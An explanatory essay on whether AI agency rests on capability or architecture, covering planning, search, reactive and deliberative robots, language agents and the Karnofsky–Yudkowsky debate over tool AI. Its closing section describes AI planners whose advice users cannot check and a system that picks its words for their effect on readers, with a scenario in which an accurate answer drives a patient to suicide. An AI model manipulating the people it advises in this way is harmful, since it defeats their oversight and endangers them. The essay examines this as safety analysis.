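# Is agency a matter of capability or of architecture? Planning, counterfactual search and the line between tool and agent

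## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that selects and carries out actions towards a goal. Researchers roughly agree on that, but they disagree about what else a system needs to count as an agent. Some look at capability, meaning whether the system can form strategies, compare alternatives and revise its plans, while others look at architecture, meaning whether it contains a planner, a stored goal and a loop that acts and then observes the result. The two tests give the same answer for many systems, but they can give different answers for a language model, whose output may look like a planner's although no engineer wrote one. This matters in practice because anyone who wants such a system to be useful without being an agent has to know which part or ability to leave out.

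Two familiar devices show that searching through options and acting without approval can occur separately. A route planner searches through thousands of routes on a stored map, estimates the travel time of each and displays the quickest. It then stops and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow the route. A thermostat computes far less. It compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off, without working out what a different choice would lead to. Yet it acts all day without anybody approving each switch. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, uses the thermostat as his simplest example of the cycle of perceiving, deciding and acting that he considers the core of any agent, while Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a tool.

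So a system can plan without acting or act without planning. The route planner also shows the difference between capability and architecture. *Capability* is what a system can reliably bring about, whatever goes on inside it. *Architecture* is the system's parts, what each part computes and how they are connected, whether engineers designed these or training produced them. Suppose someone replaced the route planner's search with an enormous table listing the best route for every pair of addresses. The architecture would change completely, but a driver looking at the screen would notice no difference. If someone instead kept the search and connected its output to the steering of a driverless car, that one new connection would let the whole system take a passenger across town.

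That connection also distinguishes a tool from an agent. A *tool* returns an answer or a plan and leaves the choice and the action to its user, while an *agent* selects and carries out the actions itself. The thermostat fits this description of an agent, but most people would hesitate to call it one, which suggests that the description is incomplete.

Researchers have long disagreed about what an agent is. In *Intelligent Agents*, a survey whose categories the field still uses, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) report the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that this question is embarrassing for agent researchers in the same way that the question of what intelligence is embarrasses the rest of AI. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no widely accepted definition, and the two company definitions they compare differ in what they specify. OpenAI's definition, "systems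 that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", specifies a result but no mechanism. Anthropic's definition has language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", so it specifies a component that controls the order of events.

### Policy, planning and search

A *policy* is the rule, explicit or learned, that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. The thermostat's policy is to heat if the room is colder than the setting. More elaborate systems also have a memory, and *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes a single agent as a policy with an explicit memory state. In symbols, a = π(o, m), where the policy π takes the latest observation o and the memory m and returns an action a. Anything that acts has a policy in this sense. The disputes are about how the system computes a and whether the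 method matters.

*Planning* is one way of computing it, in which the system chooses actions by predicting where sequences of actions would lead. This requires a *world model*, which is information for predicting the next state from a given state and action. The planner starts from the present state, uses the model to predict the state after a first action, predicts again from there, and continues until it finds a sequence that reaches the goal. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans, so practical planners need a way to avoid examining most of them.

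STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, used a simple planning method, which Wooldridge and Jennings describe. Its users gave it a symbolic description of the world, a goal state, and a list of actions with the conditions that must hold before each action and those that hold after it. The program looked for an action whose after-conditions matched the goal, treated that action's before-conditions as new goals, and worked backwards until it reached conditions that already held. If the goal is to have a box in the next room, for example, pushing it there would achieve that. The robot must be beside the box to push it, so standing beside the box becomes the next goal. The method proved ineffective on problems of even moderate complexity. *Replanning* is the further ability to change a plan when the world does not behave as the plan assumed, and a program can produce excellent plans without it.

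*Search* means generating several candidate actions or plans and comparing them before choosing. Computer chess was the early model. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that in the 1940s Alan Turing and others worked out how a machine could lay out a tree of possible moves and replies, score the positions at the ends of the branches, and pick the move with the best outcome against the opponent's strongest replies. They simulated the procedure by hand against human players. In *counterfactual search*, the system compares options by their predicted outcomes, including options it does not take. The route planner does this when it estimates travel times for the routes it rejects. Planning does not require this comparison. A planner can look ahead along one path and accept the first sequence of actions that reaches the goal, without ranking it against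 any other.

Some systems get their policy from training. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase that reward. *Model-free* describes a system whose trainers gave it neither a world model nor a planning procedure. The term doesn't cover what the trained network computes, so the network might still have *look-ahead*, the internal use of information about later moves to choose the present one. Researchers have searched for look-ahead in chess networks that play without a search program.

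A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, usually with further training to follow instructions. When called once, it returns some text and stops, much as the route planner does. A *scaffold* is the program around the model that turns it into something that acts, by deciding when to call it, with what text and tools, and in what order. Benchmark organisers often call this a "harness". A plain scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model returns text that names a tool, such as a command that runs a program's tests. The scaffold executes the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this loop as continuing until the system reaches the goal or exhausts its budget.

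Engineers can add many components to this loop. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, lists memory, world models, planners, tool routers and critics among those in current designs. One scaffold may require a numbered plan first and then give the model one step at a time, while another lets the model choose each action based on what has happened so far. "Architecture" therefore covers two layers in these systems, either of which could contain a planner: a scaffold that people wrote and can read, and a network whose organisation came from training.

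### Reactive, deliberative and hybrid systems

Most of this vocabulary comes from an argument about robots. In the early decades of AI, researchers assumed that an artificial agent would have a planner at its centre. Wooldridge and Jennings call such a system *deliberative*, meaning that it contains an explicit symbolic model of the world and decides by logical, or at least logic-like, reasoning over that model. Shakey, a mobile robot that SRI built in the late 1960s, is the best-known case. It sensed its surroundings and built a model of them, and a planner then used only that model to produce a path for the robot to follow. Brooks calls this scheme sense-model-plan-act.

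Shakey worked in rooms that engineers had specially prepared and that mostly stayed still. Even there, with the largest computers of the day doing the work off board, Brooks described Shakey and its successors as excruciatingly slow. Most of the processing went into perception and model-building, and little into planning or acting. In some experiments, a "gremlin" secretly moved a block during a run of many hours. Shakey did not notice the move when it happened, but might detect the change later if it affected the current subtask. Theoretical results that David Chapman published in 1987 were also discouraging. As Wooldridge and Jennings summarise them, they indicated that even refined planning techniques would prove unusable in any system that has to act under time pressure.

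*Reactive* systems have no central symbolic model and do no complex symbolic reasoning. The simplest give fixed responses to present conditions, as the thermostat does. Brooks built robots out of layers of such behaviours, which compete for control of the machine, with basic layers such as obstacle avoidance taking precedence over those above them. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes the layers as parallel producers of activity, each connected directly to the world through perception and action, and reports that the robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices. As Wooldridge and Jennings state it, his general claim was that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations or explicit abstract reasoning "of the kind that symbolic AI proposes". He argued that complete internal models are impossible to obtain and that competent action does not require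 them. He added that an observer may legitimately speak of such a machine's beliefs and goals even though it manipulates no symbols that stand for them.

The robots are good evidence that a machine can move around competently in a changing environment without a planner, but weaker evidence about strategy. Botti observes that purely reactive agents struggle with long-term strategic behaviour, and Lassiter and Bent report a related objection, that such an agent can act only in situations its designers considered beforehand. Brooks's claim is also narrower than the title *Intelligence Without Representation* suggests. He rejected explicit symbolic representations and complete models of the world, which leaves room for other kinds of internal representation. A network that has learned to encode something about future states, in a form no programmer chose, is a different case, which the 1991 robots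 could not settle.

An agent that uses no symbols at run time can still be the product of earlier reasoning about goals. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling wrote down an agent's goals and the facts about its world in logical form, then used a compiler to turn this specification into a circuit. The circuit manipulated no symbolic expressions. All of that work happened before the agent ran, much as in the route planner whose search was replaced with a table.

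*Hybrid* systems combine a deliberative part and a reactive part. The reactive part handles whatever cannot wait, often with priority, and the deliberative part makes the longer plans. The hard problem is deciding which part controls the machine at a given moment. Botti writes that this design had become the norm for complex robots and software agents by the 1990s. Brooks thought that hybrids performed slightly better because of their reactive part, but only pushed the limits of their deliberative part a little further off.

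*Intelligence without Robots*, a critical reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that operating systems and databases are real environments too. Today's language-model agents mostly work in environments of that kind. These agents fit the three categories awkwardly, because the categories depend on being able to identify a system's parts from its design.

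### Four systems to keep in view

Two distinctions from this history can divide systems differently. One is whether the system has a built-in planner, a component that works out sequences of actions in advance. The other is whether the system shows flexible strategic behaviour, meaning that it pursues an aim over many steps and changes course when a step fails.

| | Little or no flexible strategic behaviour | Flexible strategic behaviour |
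|---|---|---|
| **Planner built in** | Route planner: compares thousands of routes, displays one and stops | HOMER: plans, acts and changes its plans as it goes |
| **No planner built in** | Thermostat: one fixed response to the temperature | Plain coding agent: a language model that calls software tools in a loop |

In 1990, Steven Vere and Timothy Bickmore described HOMER, a simulated robot submarine that took instructions in a subset of English with a vocabulary of about 800 words. The instructions were typically to collect or move objects in "Seaworld", a two-dimensional environment that HOMER had only partial information about. HOMER planned how to carry them out and, as Wooldridge and Jennings report, modified the plan during execution when necessary. Its flexibility was limited to this small environment.

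The coding agent is the entry that could be disputed. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists Anthropic's Claude Code among the digital agents that work with terminals, websites and other software, and notes that most modern agents already have components for planning. The cell therefore refers to a coding agent with no planning step in its scaffold, whether or not training has produced something like a planner inside the network.

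A test for agency that requires only a planner counts the route planner and HOMER as agents. One that requires only flexible strategic behaviour counts HOMER and the coding agent, and one that requires only action without step-by-step approval counts everything except the route planner. HOMER passes all three tests, so it is a poor case for deciding between them.

### Three questions, and the evidence for them

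Does the ability to plan make a system an agent? A thermostat acts, which suggests that action alone is not enough, and a route planner raises the same doubt about planning alone. Chai and Railton use "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. Their definition of "agent" therefore includes both capability and architecture, which this report's question presents as alternatives.

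A narrower question is whether an agent must reason counterfactually, about what would follow from actions it does not take. HOMER's designers gave it a planner, but a system might act well in many situations using only learned responses. Chai and Railton think current language models have a relatively shallow ability to handle "what if" questions, and they leave open how close agents built on such models can get to genuine counterfactual reasoning.

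The last question is whether hand-coded planning steps limit a system's capacity to find solutions or preserve it. Chai and Railton hold that the more of an agent's responses are wired in, the less flexibly it adapts. They cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose developers argued that its play improved as they removed human input. But AlphaZero kept a tree search that its programmers had written, so the example supports removing human knowledge of the game more clearly than removing a planner.

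Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Conceptual analysis tests proposed definitions against clear cases to show what each one includes. The tool-versus-agent argument concerns whether people could restrict a very capable system to giving advice, and what they would lose by doing so. Formal theorems establish what a system must encode if it performs well enough over a stated range of tasks, but they hold only under their assumptions. Researchers can find planning that no designer put there by inspecting trained networks, though their findings cover only the networks they inspect. Behavioural tests and field records measure what systems accomplish, and researchers must infer the mechanism. Controlled comparisons hold the language model fixed and vary the scaffold, so they are the most direct way to measure how much a hand-written planning step improves or worsens performance.

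## Analysis of the concept: which abilities or parts make an agent

Proposed tests of agency differ in what an observer must examine. One test requires only a record of what the system does. Others require certain mental operations, such as comparing plans, but don't specify which part of the system performs them. Some descriptions also name separate components, such as a file of memories and a planning step. Capability and architecture are therefore two ends of a range, and most published accounts fall between them.

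### Agency as a pattern in behaviour

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. People can predict when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

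An observer can narrow down a chess program's likely moves without knowing how the program works, by assuming that it wants to win. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and the observer can discount the rest.

Dennett claimed that if an observer can make many reliable predictions about a system's behaviour this way, the system really does have beliefs and desires. This defines a believer, which he also calls an *intentional system*, and he gives no separate definition of "agent". But the method begins by treating the system as a rational agent, so it is a natural test of agency. The AI-safety researcher Nate Soares later used "wanting" in a similarly behaviourist sense.

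One objection is that the stance admits too much. Dennett applies it to clams, lightning and apple trees that are "cautious" about blossoming. His own hardest case is a lectern that is said to believe it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett replies that the stance adds no predictive power here, because the observer already knew the lectern would not move and chose the belief and desire to fit. The stance often adds a great deal with people, animals and computers, because no other method of predicting their behaviour is practical.

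This excludes the lectern, but it seems to make agency depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat gains nothing by crediting it with beliefs, and Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict human beings just as completely from physics alone. Dennett answers that observers may choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Martians who calculated every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors would still miss the real pattern that countless other movements, by other people on other telephones, would have had the same effect on the market.

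A thermostat still qualifies as an agent by this test. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food unifies events that a physiologist would describe separately. A thermostat does badly by this standard because the same simple mechanism explains every time it switches the boiler on or off.

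Dennett prefers to keep the thermostat as a "degenerate" case and show what it would take to improve it. As it stands, its controller could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose engineers give it an eye to recognise shivering occupants, an ear to hear complaints, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes its internal structure more complex and makes it less suitable for any job except heating that room. If someone moved the improved device to a different environment, it would detect the change and adjust. The causal definition of agents, on which some formal results rest, uses the related idea that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects.

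A behavioural test therefore still constrains a system's internal structure, but only loosely. Dennett considered the intentional pattern in human behaviour beyond doubt, but treated the idea that the brain contains a distinct state for each belief as a further hypothesis. He thought some version of it would prove correct, mainly because complexity grows so quickly. Adding ten per cent more inputs or possible behaviours can multiply a system's internal complexity many times over, so a finite brain must use some compact and extensible form of representation. The same growth limits the enormous table that could replace a route planner's search. Engineers could perhaps build one for every pair of addresses in a city, but not for every situation a person might meet. Flexible behaviour is therefore evidence that a system is organised internally, but it does not show how.

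### Abilities that come in degrees

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks behaviour is too weak a guide to unfamiliar systems. He argues in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) that the intentional stance works only for an observer who already knows roughly which goals a system is likely to have. People know this about other people and about animals such as clams, but not about a network with a trillion parameters. A system can also pursue a goal without taking the best action, and an observer may mistake its error for the pursuit of a different goal. It doesn't help to define an agent as whatever maximises a *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, because practically any behaviour maximises some such function.

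Ngo therefore wants a definition based on how the system thinks. Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Ngo considers this definition promising but doubts that anyone can say what a human brain explicitly represents. The definition also does not distinguish human planners from gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small adjustments. He proposes a list of six traits instead.

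| Trait | What the system does | What a low score might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model with a detailed picture of the world that omits the model itself |
| Planning | Considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones | A question-answering system that considers only the order in which to solve subproblems |
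| Consequentialism | Chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who follows a rule whatever comes of it |
| Scale | Responds to effects over large distances and long periods | A system that cares only about small, nearby events |
| Coherence | Works as a unified whole towards the plan it judges best | A person torn between an impulse and a considered aim |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | A system that can carry out a plan but cannot rethink it |

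Ngo presents the list as a starting point and does not claim it is complete. Each trait is a matter of degree, and a system can score high on one and low on another. A calculator probably has none of them. A GPS navigator is somewhat consequentialist, since it reroutes people around congestion. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to varying degrees.

Chai and Railton also treat agency as a profile of abilities, with seven dimensions. An agent can have:

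- *representation*, the ability to detect and represent its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it;
- *goal-directedness*, the ability to have or acquire goals and direct its resources towards them;
- *expectation*, the ability to assign expected values to the available behaviours;
- *decision-making*, the ability to select and start a behaviour on that or some other basis;
- *planning and self-monitoring*, the ability to form and carry out sequences of actions over time;
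- *learning*, the ability to revise expectations when outcomes differ from them;
- *autonomy*, the ability to exercise the other six more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton call the combination a "functional kind" because these capacities, working together, make it possible to pursue a goal over time in varied circumstances. A motion-sensitive light switch has only the minimum, a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robotic vacuum cleaner can learn the map of a room and check periodically for dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the larva or the vacuum cleaner some claim to be an agent, provided people remember how limited each one is. On this view, counterfactual reasoning, in which a system compares the expected values of several behaviours, adds to agency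 but is not required for it.

Both lists consist of abilities, but neither is purely behavioural. "Considers a wide range of plans" describes something that happens inside a system. The giant table of routes would give the same answers as a search program without considering any plans. Chai and Railton explicitly define an agent through its internal architecture, but they do not prescribe one design. Some of the agents they describe are built on a single large model, and others combine several components.

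Ngo goes further and distrusts any label based on a system's design. He predicts that an advanced system trained without a model of the world would end up planning with an implicit one. He also predicts that the architecture of a system given such a model would reveal very little about how it actually thinks. He later told Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that human-level AI certainly needs explicit reasoning but that engineers don't have to build it in. He was unsure how far this extends, because some search procedures are very useful and seem hard for a network to learn.

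### Whether intelligence brings agency with it

Ngo describes agency as a set of capabilities that a system has to develop in training and that "won't arise without selection for it", however intelligent the system is. In humans, understanding the world and changing it seem inseparable, but evolution selected our ancestors for their ability to act, and a system trained mainly to answer questions faces no such pressure. The human visual system, for example, does very useful processing with hardly any goals of its own. Ngo also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills which seem hard to people are often easy for machines and vice versa, which suggests that scientific reasoning might be easier to build than goals and desires.

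He also gives the opposing arguments. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue goals in an open-ended environment, and training AI in complex environments would reward systems that strategise over long periods. He also expected economic pressure to favour more agentic systems because they would be more useful. Chai and Railton give arguments of this kind more weight. They think that acting is a primary way of learning, since each action tests an expectation, and that intelligence could emerge in nature only because agency evolved alongside it.

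Evolution cannot settle the matter, because it selected for thought and action together. The history of language models provides somewhat better evidence. Chai and Railton write that early versions of ChatGPT answered questions and wrote poems but only reacted to prompts, while later systems could also gather information, use tools and buy a cinema ticket without being told each step. Broad competence with language came before much independent action, which supports Ngo's view. Developers then added the missing abilities, much as he had predicted on economic grounds.

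### Plans as commitments

Both lists treat planning as one ability among several. Michael Bratman's planning theory gives it a more specific role. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. According to *Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman 2017), plans settle practical questions about the future, pose problems about means, filter the possible solutions and guide action. Adopting a plan therefore involves treating the question of what to do as settled, not just having a description of a good sequence of actions.

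Cariani illustrates this in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* with a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical. Once the traveller has decided to go, they have to find a train and a hotel, and can ignore events elsewhere that weekend. Then a favourite artist announces a concert near home. The traveller may now *reconsider* the plan, which means reopening the question of whether to go, without necessarily *revising* it. If they choose the concert, other intentions have to change too, such as staying at the hotel. People with limited time and attention need plans that are stable enough for them to finish complicated projects but can still change when something unexpected happens.

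In the late 1980s, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this theory into a design for a machine, later called IRMA. It stores beliefs, desires, a library of known plans, and intentions organised into current plans. A filter discards options that conflict with the current plans, but an override lets a few of them be considered anyway, as happens with the concert announcement. Cariani explains that the override must use much less computation than full deliberation, or the machine might as well deliberate about everything. The override must therefore be fallible, because if a check that used so little computation always predicted the result of deliberation, deliberation would be unnecessary.

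IRMA has labelled parts, but the theory behind it is about what intentions do. Philosophers disagree about whether an intention is just a combination of beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks this hardly matters for building artificial agents, because intentions have a distinct role in the system either way. Bratman's account is therefore closer to an architectural view than Dennett's, though it does not require a component that engineers could identify. It also describes the agency of planners with limited resources, rather than the minimum any agent must have.

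Whether planning really works this way is in dispute. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, defines planning as "simulation of outcomes from future decisions using a model of the environment", a definition it draws from reinforcement learning. Its evidence is a kind of experiment in which an early choice affects which later choices become available. As a made-up example, suppose button A leads to room X 70 per cent of the time and to room Y otherwise, while button B does the reverse. The best option in room X pays 2 and the best in room Y pays 10. A system with a model of the buttons can calculate:

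- A: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4
- B: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6

The system presses B. If it learns that the probabilities have swapped, it can switch to A at once, whereas a system that has stored only each button's past results must first get some poor results from B. Studies of complex choice tasks often find that subjects' choices reflect these probabilities.

According to the abstract, this undermines Bratman's claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and moves a person from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The simulation already includes the means, so the agent selects means and ends together. The experiments are good evidence that agents simulate, but weaker evidence against commitment, because a task with two button presses gives participants no reason to keep a plan over time. Bratman's theory concerns agents that lack the resources to recalculate everything, and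 Cariani accepts that a separate filter is useless when deliberation takes almost no effort. A plan can thus be either the result of a calculation or a commitment that shapes later calculations, and a route planner produces plans only in the first sense.

### Parts around a language model

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the most architectural description of an agent. They focus on *language agents*, which are language models with a scaffold that lets them observe, remember and plan. They say that a language model alone cannot form memories or execute long-term plans, and that the surrounding architecture makes it a "full-fledged" planning agent.

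Their main example is a set of characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character starts with a written backstory that includes its occupation, relationships and goals. The program records the character's observations as English sentences in a "memory stream". It then prompts the language model to score the memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day, which the character can revise as events occur. One character's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like, then worked their answers into the plan.

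Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such a system has beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories. On a theory like Dennett's, the party is enough evidence, because little besides beliefs and desires would explain so many conversations. Other theories require internal representations that carry meaning and cause behaviour, and the sentences in the memory stream qualify. They allow that a theory modelled closely on human psychology might still exclude these systems.

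However, the parts are less separate than their names suggest, because the same language model scores the memories, draws the conclusions and writes the plan. The scaffold supplies the files and sets the order of the calls. A simpler loop might get similar work from the model without a separate planning call. Chai and Railton note that newer reasoning models use extra computation during inference, guided by external feedback.

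### Four cases

The accounts are easier to compare when they are applied to the same systems, as in the table. The animal in the table is an imaginary rat that has run one maze so often that it keeps taking the old turn even after an experimenter moves the food. Dennett discusses the thermostat himself, and Ngo's remarks cover GPS navigators and most animals. Many of the other entries are inferences from the accounts' stated criteria.

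| Account | Thermostat | Route planner | Habit-driven rat | Language model in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes, as a degenerate case | Yes, within its narrow task | Mostly, but the stance mispredicts the old turn | Yes, if its apparent goals predict its actions |
| Bratman, on planning agency | No | No: it produces a plan without commitment | No, if habit is all it has | Only if earlier plans constrain later choices |
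| Ngo | Almost none of the traits | Slight, mainly consequentialism | Partial, with little flexibility | Uneven, depending on model and task |
| Chai and Railton | Minimal | Low: it compares options but initiates little | Partial: it perceives and learns but plans little | Higher, though learning and autonomy vary |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, on language agents | No | No | Outside the category | Yes with memory, reflection and planning; unclear for a plain loop |

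The disagreement about the thermostat is more about words than facts, since everyone agrees on how little it does. The route planner is a more instructive case. It compares far more alternatives than the rat, but most of the accounts rate it low because it lacks commitment, initiative and any concern beyond the next journey. More search would not add any of these. The rat plans little, but it perceives and learns a good deal and directs much of its own movement.

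A system that leaves the physical action to a person may still be an agent. Chai and Railton describe smart glasses that guide a wearer through a task and adapt their instructions to what the wearer does. They count this as an agent that acts on its surroundings indirectly, through the wearer. A navigation program that keeps giving new directions as traffic changes comes close to this, but one that displays a single route and stops does not.

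For the language model, the accounts differ over where to look for the plan. The plan's location doesn't matter for Dennett's test, while the language-agent description makes the surrounding program important. On Bratman's theory, what matters is whether the plan affects later choices. A file labelled "plan" is therefore weak evidence of commitment, since a scaffold may store a numbered plan that the model ignores by the fourth step. A model with no planning component may still write an intention early on and keep to it.

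The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. Ngo wanted to know which AI systems might seek power, so he included scale. Chai and Railton were interested in how action contributes to problem-solving, so they included learning. A different purpose can justify a different list without showing that the other is mistaken.

### Acting without an explicit plan

Any account that makes planning essential to agency has to accommodate the things people do without an explicit plan, such as braking when a child runs into the road, scratching an itch, or driving home by a familiar route while thinking about something else. If every action needed an explicit plan, much of what people do would not count as action.

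Part of the answer is that a small, automatic movement can belong to a planned activity without appearing in the plan, because plans leave out details. In Cariani's example, someone who intends to buy cheese for a pasta dish does not plan the exact number of grams. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* offers another answer, that simulation can work at several levels of detail, from deciding to get a drink to choosing the angle of the arm. Many small movements would then count as planned, but this answer needs evidence that people run such simulations when they act from habit.

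Neither answer covers the itch or the sudden braking. A better reply distinguishes having the ability to plan from using it. Ngo points out that intelligent agents, like humans, may not always apply their ability to plan, and Chai and Railton's definition requires only that a system be capable of agency. A driver on a familiar road can still plan a new route if the road is closed. The objection therefore shows that some actions require no plan, but it doesn't show that an agent can lack the ability to make one.

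Even that weaker requirement excludes the sponge larva, and also the rat if it has only habits. Someone interested in long-term strategy may accept this, but it is a poor result for a general definition of agency. Planning is better understood as making agency more powerful and extending it further in time. People also do not always meet the ideal of revising plans only for good reasons. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's norm of stability needs a supplement, "plasticity", mainly for cases in which people abandon plans without reconsidering them.

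### The case for calling AI a tool

In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School, rejects the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. She holds that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, which roughly means looking ahead, acting on purpose, regulating its own conduct and reflecting on itself. Machines are not currently capable of these, she writes. She also objects that talk of "collaboration" with AI treats people and artefacts as equals, and she wants humans to remain in control and technology to serve their purposes.

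Her criteria are abilities, and some of them overlap with the lists above. Forethought resembles planning, and self-reactiveness resembles self-monitoring. Because she says "currently", evidence about what present systems do could bear on her claim, but her short essay offers no test of it. Chai and Railton agree with her that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, but they hold that a system can have a considerable degree of agency without these.

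Margaryan's point about purposes is harder to dismiss. Chai and Railton accept that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, as a passenger sets the destination of a driverless taxi, but they do not think an agent has to choose its own ultimate goals. A coding agent that works unattended for an hour may choose hundreds of actions that its user never sees and still serve the user's purpose throughout, which makes it a tool in Margaryan's sense. Human control of such a system depends on who makes those intermediate choices as well as on who sets the goal.

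## The tool-versus-agent argument

If people control a system by making its intermediate choices, one option is to build systems that leave every choice to them. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of very intelligent machines. The institute hoped to design a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals would be safe for humanity. His second objection, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected a safer possibility. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle every kind of intellectual task, might work as a tool and have no goals.

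### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which displays its best-scoring route and leaves the driver free to ignore it. No part of the program works to get the driver to follow the route, so there is no reason to expect it to misreport the traffic.

He compared two sets of instructions that share their first step:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the existing data D.
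2. *As a tool:* summarise the calculation for the user, including A, its likely effects and other actions that score well. *As an agent:* carry out A.

The first step is a counterfactual search, because it compares actions by their predicted results. On this view, a system could be extremely good at such searches without being an agent, since only the second step makes it one. Programmers can rewrite that step whenever they can separate it from the first. IBM's Watson spoke its answers when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

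Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an "oracle", which AI-safety researchers usually pictured as a system with its own goals that people confine to answering questions. The tool needs no confinement, and he thought that saying it wants anything was a category error.

Part of this is true by construction, because if the search is a separate step, its output can go to a screen instead of a motor. The claim that a general AI would contain such a step is a prediction, and Karnofsky gave two reasons for it. Nearly all the software he knew worked this way. It also seemed to him, though he was not highly confident, that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before executing any. But a trained network may produce its next action directly, with no list of scored alternatives to display, and Brooks's robots had no such list either.

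Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. A tool can flag missing data, and a person can then decide whether to collect it. A tool can also be part of a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds. Someone might still build an agent to gain power over rivals, but he thought the remedy was security against reckless people. A person in such a hurry would be unlikely to use the institute's theory of Friendliness.

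A comment under the repost raises a difficulty with the first step. The program could predict what would happen *if people carried out A* or what would happen *if the program displayed A*. These can differ, because a side street may be the quickest route for one driver but slow if the program recommends it to ten thousand. Under the second reading, the program predicts the effects of its own display, which makes displaying a route an action like any other.

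### Yudkowsky's reply: who can check the plan?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied. He allowed that a planning tool that only gives advice might turn out to be the best design, but objected that describing it in English hides the hard parts. Such a system has to understand what its user values, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without examining every possible one, and explain the result. An agent needs most of the same machinery, so he expected the two to be much more alike inside than outside.

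Even in route planning, the recommendation depends on how the program searches as well as on what it scores. Yudkowsky said he would begin with A*, a standard search method that avoids checking every route. For each partial route, it adds the distance covered so far, *g*, to an estimate of the distance remaining, *h*, and extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the method finds the shortest route. A faster version multiplies *h* by a weight *w* greater than 1, but guarantees only that its route is at most *w* times as long as the shortest. With *w* = 1.2 and a shortest route of 50 kilometres, the program might show the driver a route of up to 60 kilometres.

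General problems come with no such guarantee, and the search may have to be very inventive. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. No human brain can find those solutions unaided, so people studied the structure of the problem and wrote a new kind of program to find them. To outdo humanity at such tasks, a planner must be able to do original research and write its own code, whether or not it is allowed to act on the results.

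The results are also hard to check. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. The user still makes the final decision, but has to take the program's recommendation on trust.

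Designers could respond by scoring the explanation too, for instance by how accurate the user's beliefs are after reading it. The program would then choose its words by their effect on the reader. A commenter had imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system does nothing except answer that death is certain and near, and the patient, in despair, ends their own life. The forecast was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost.

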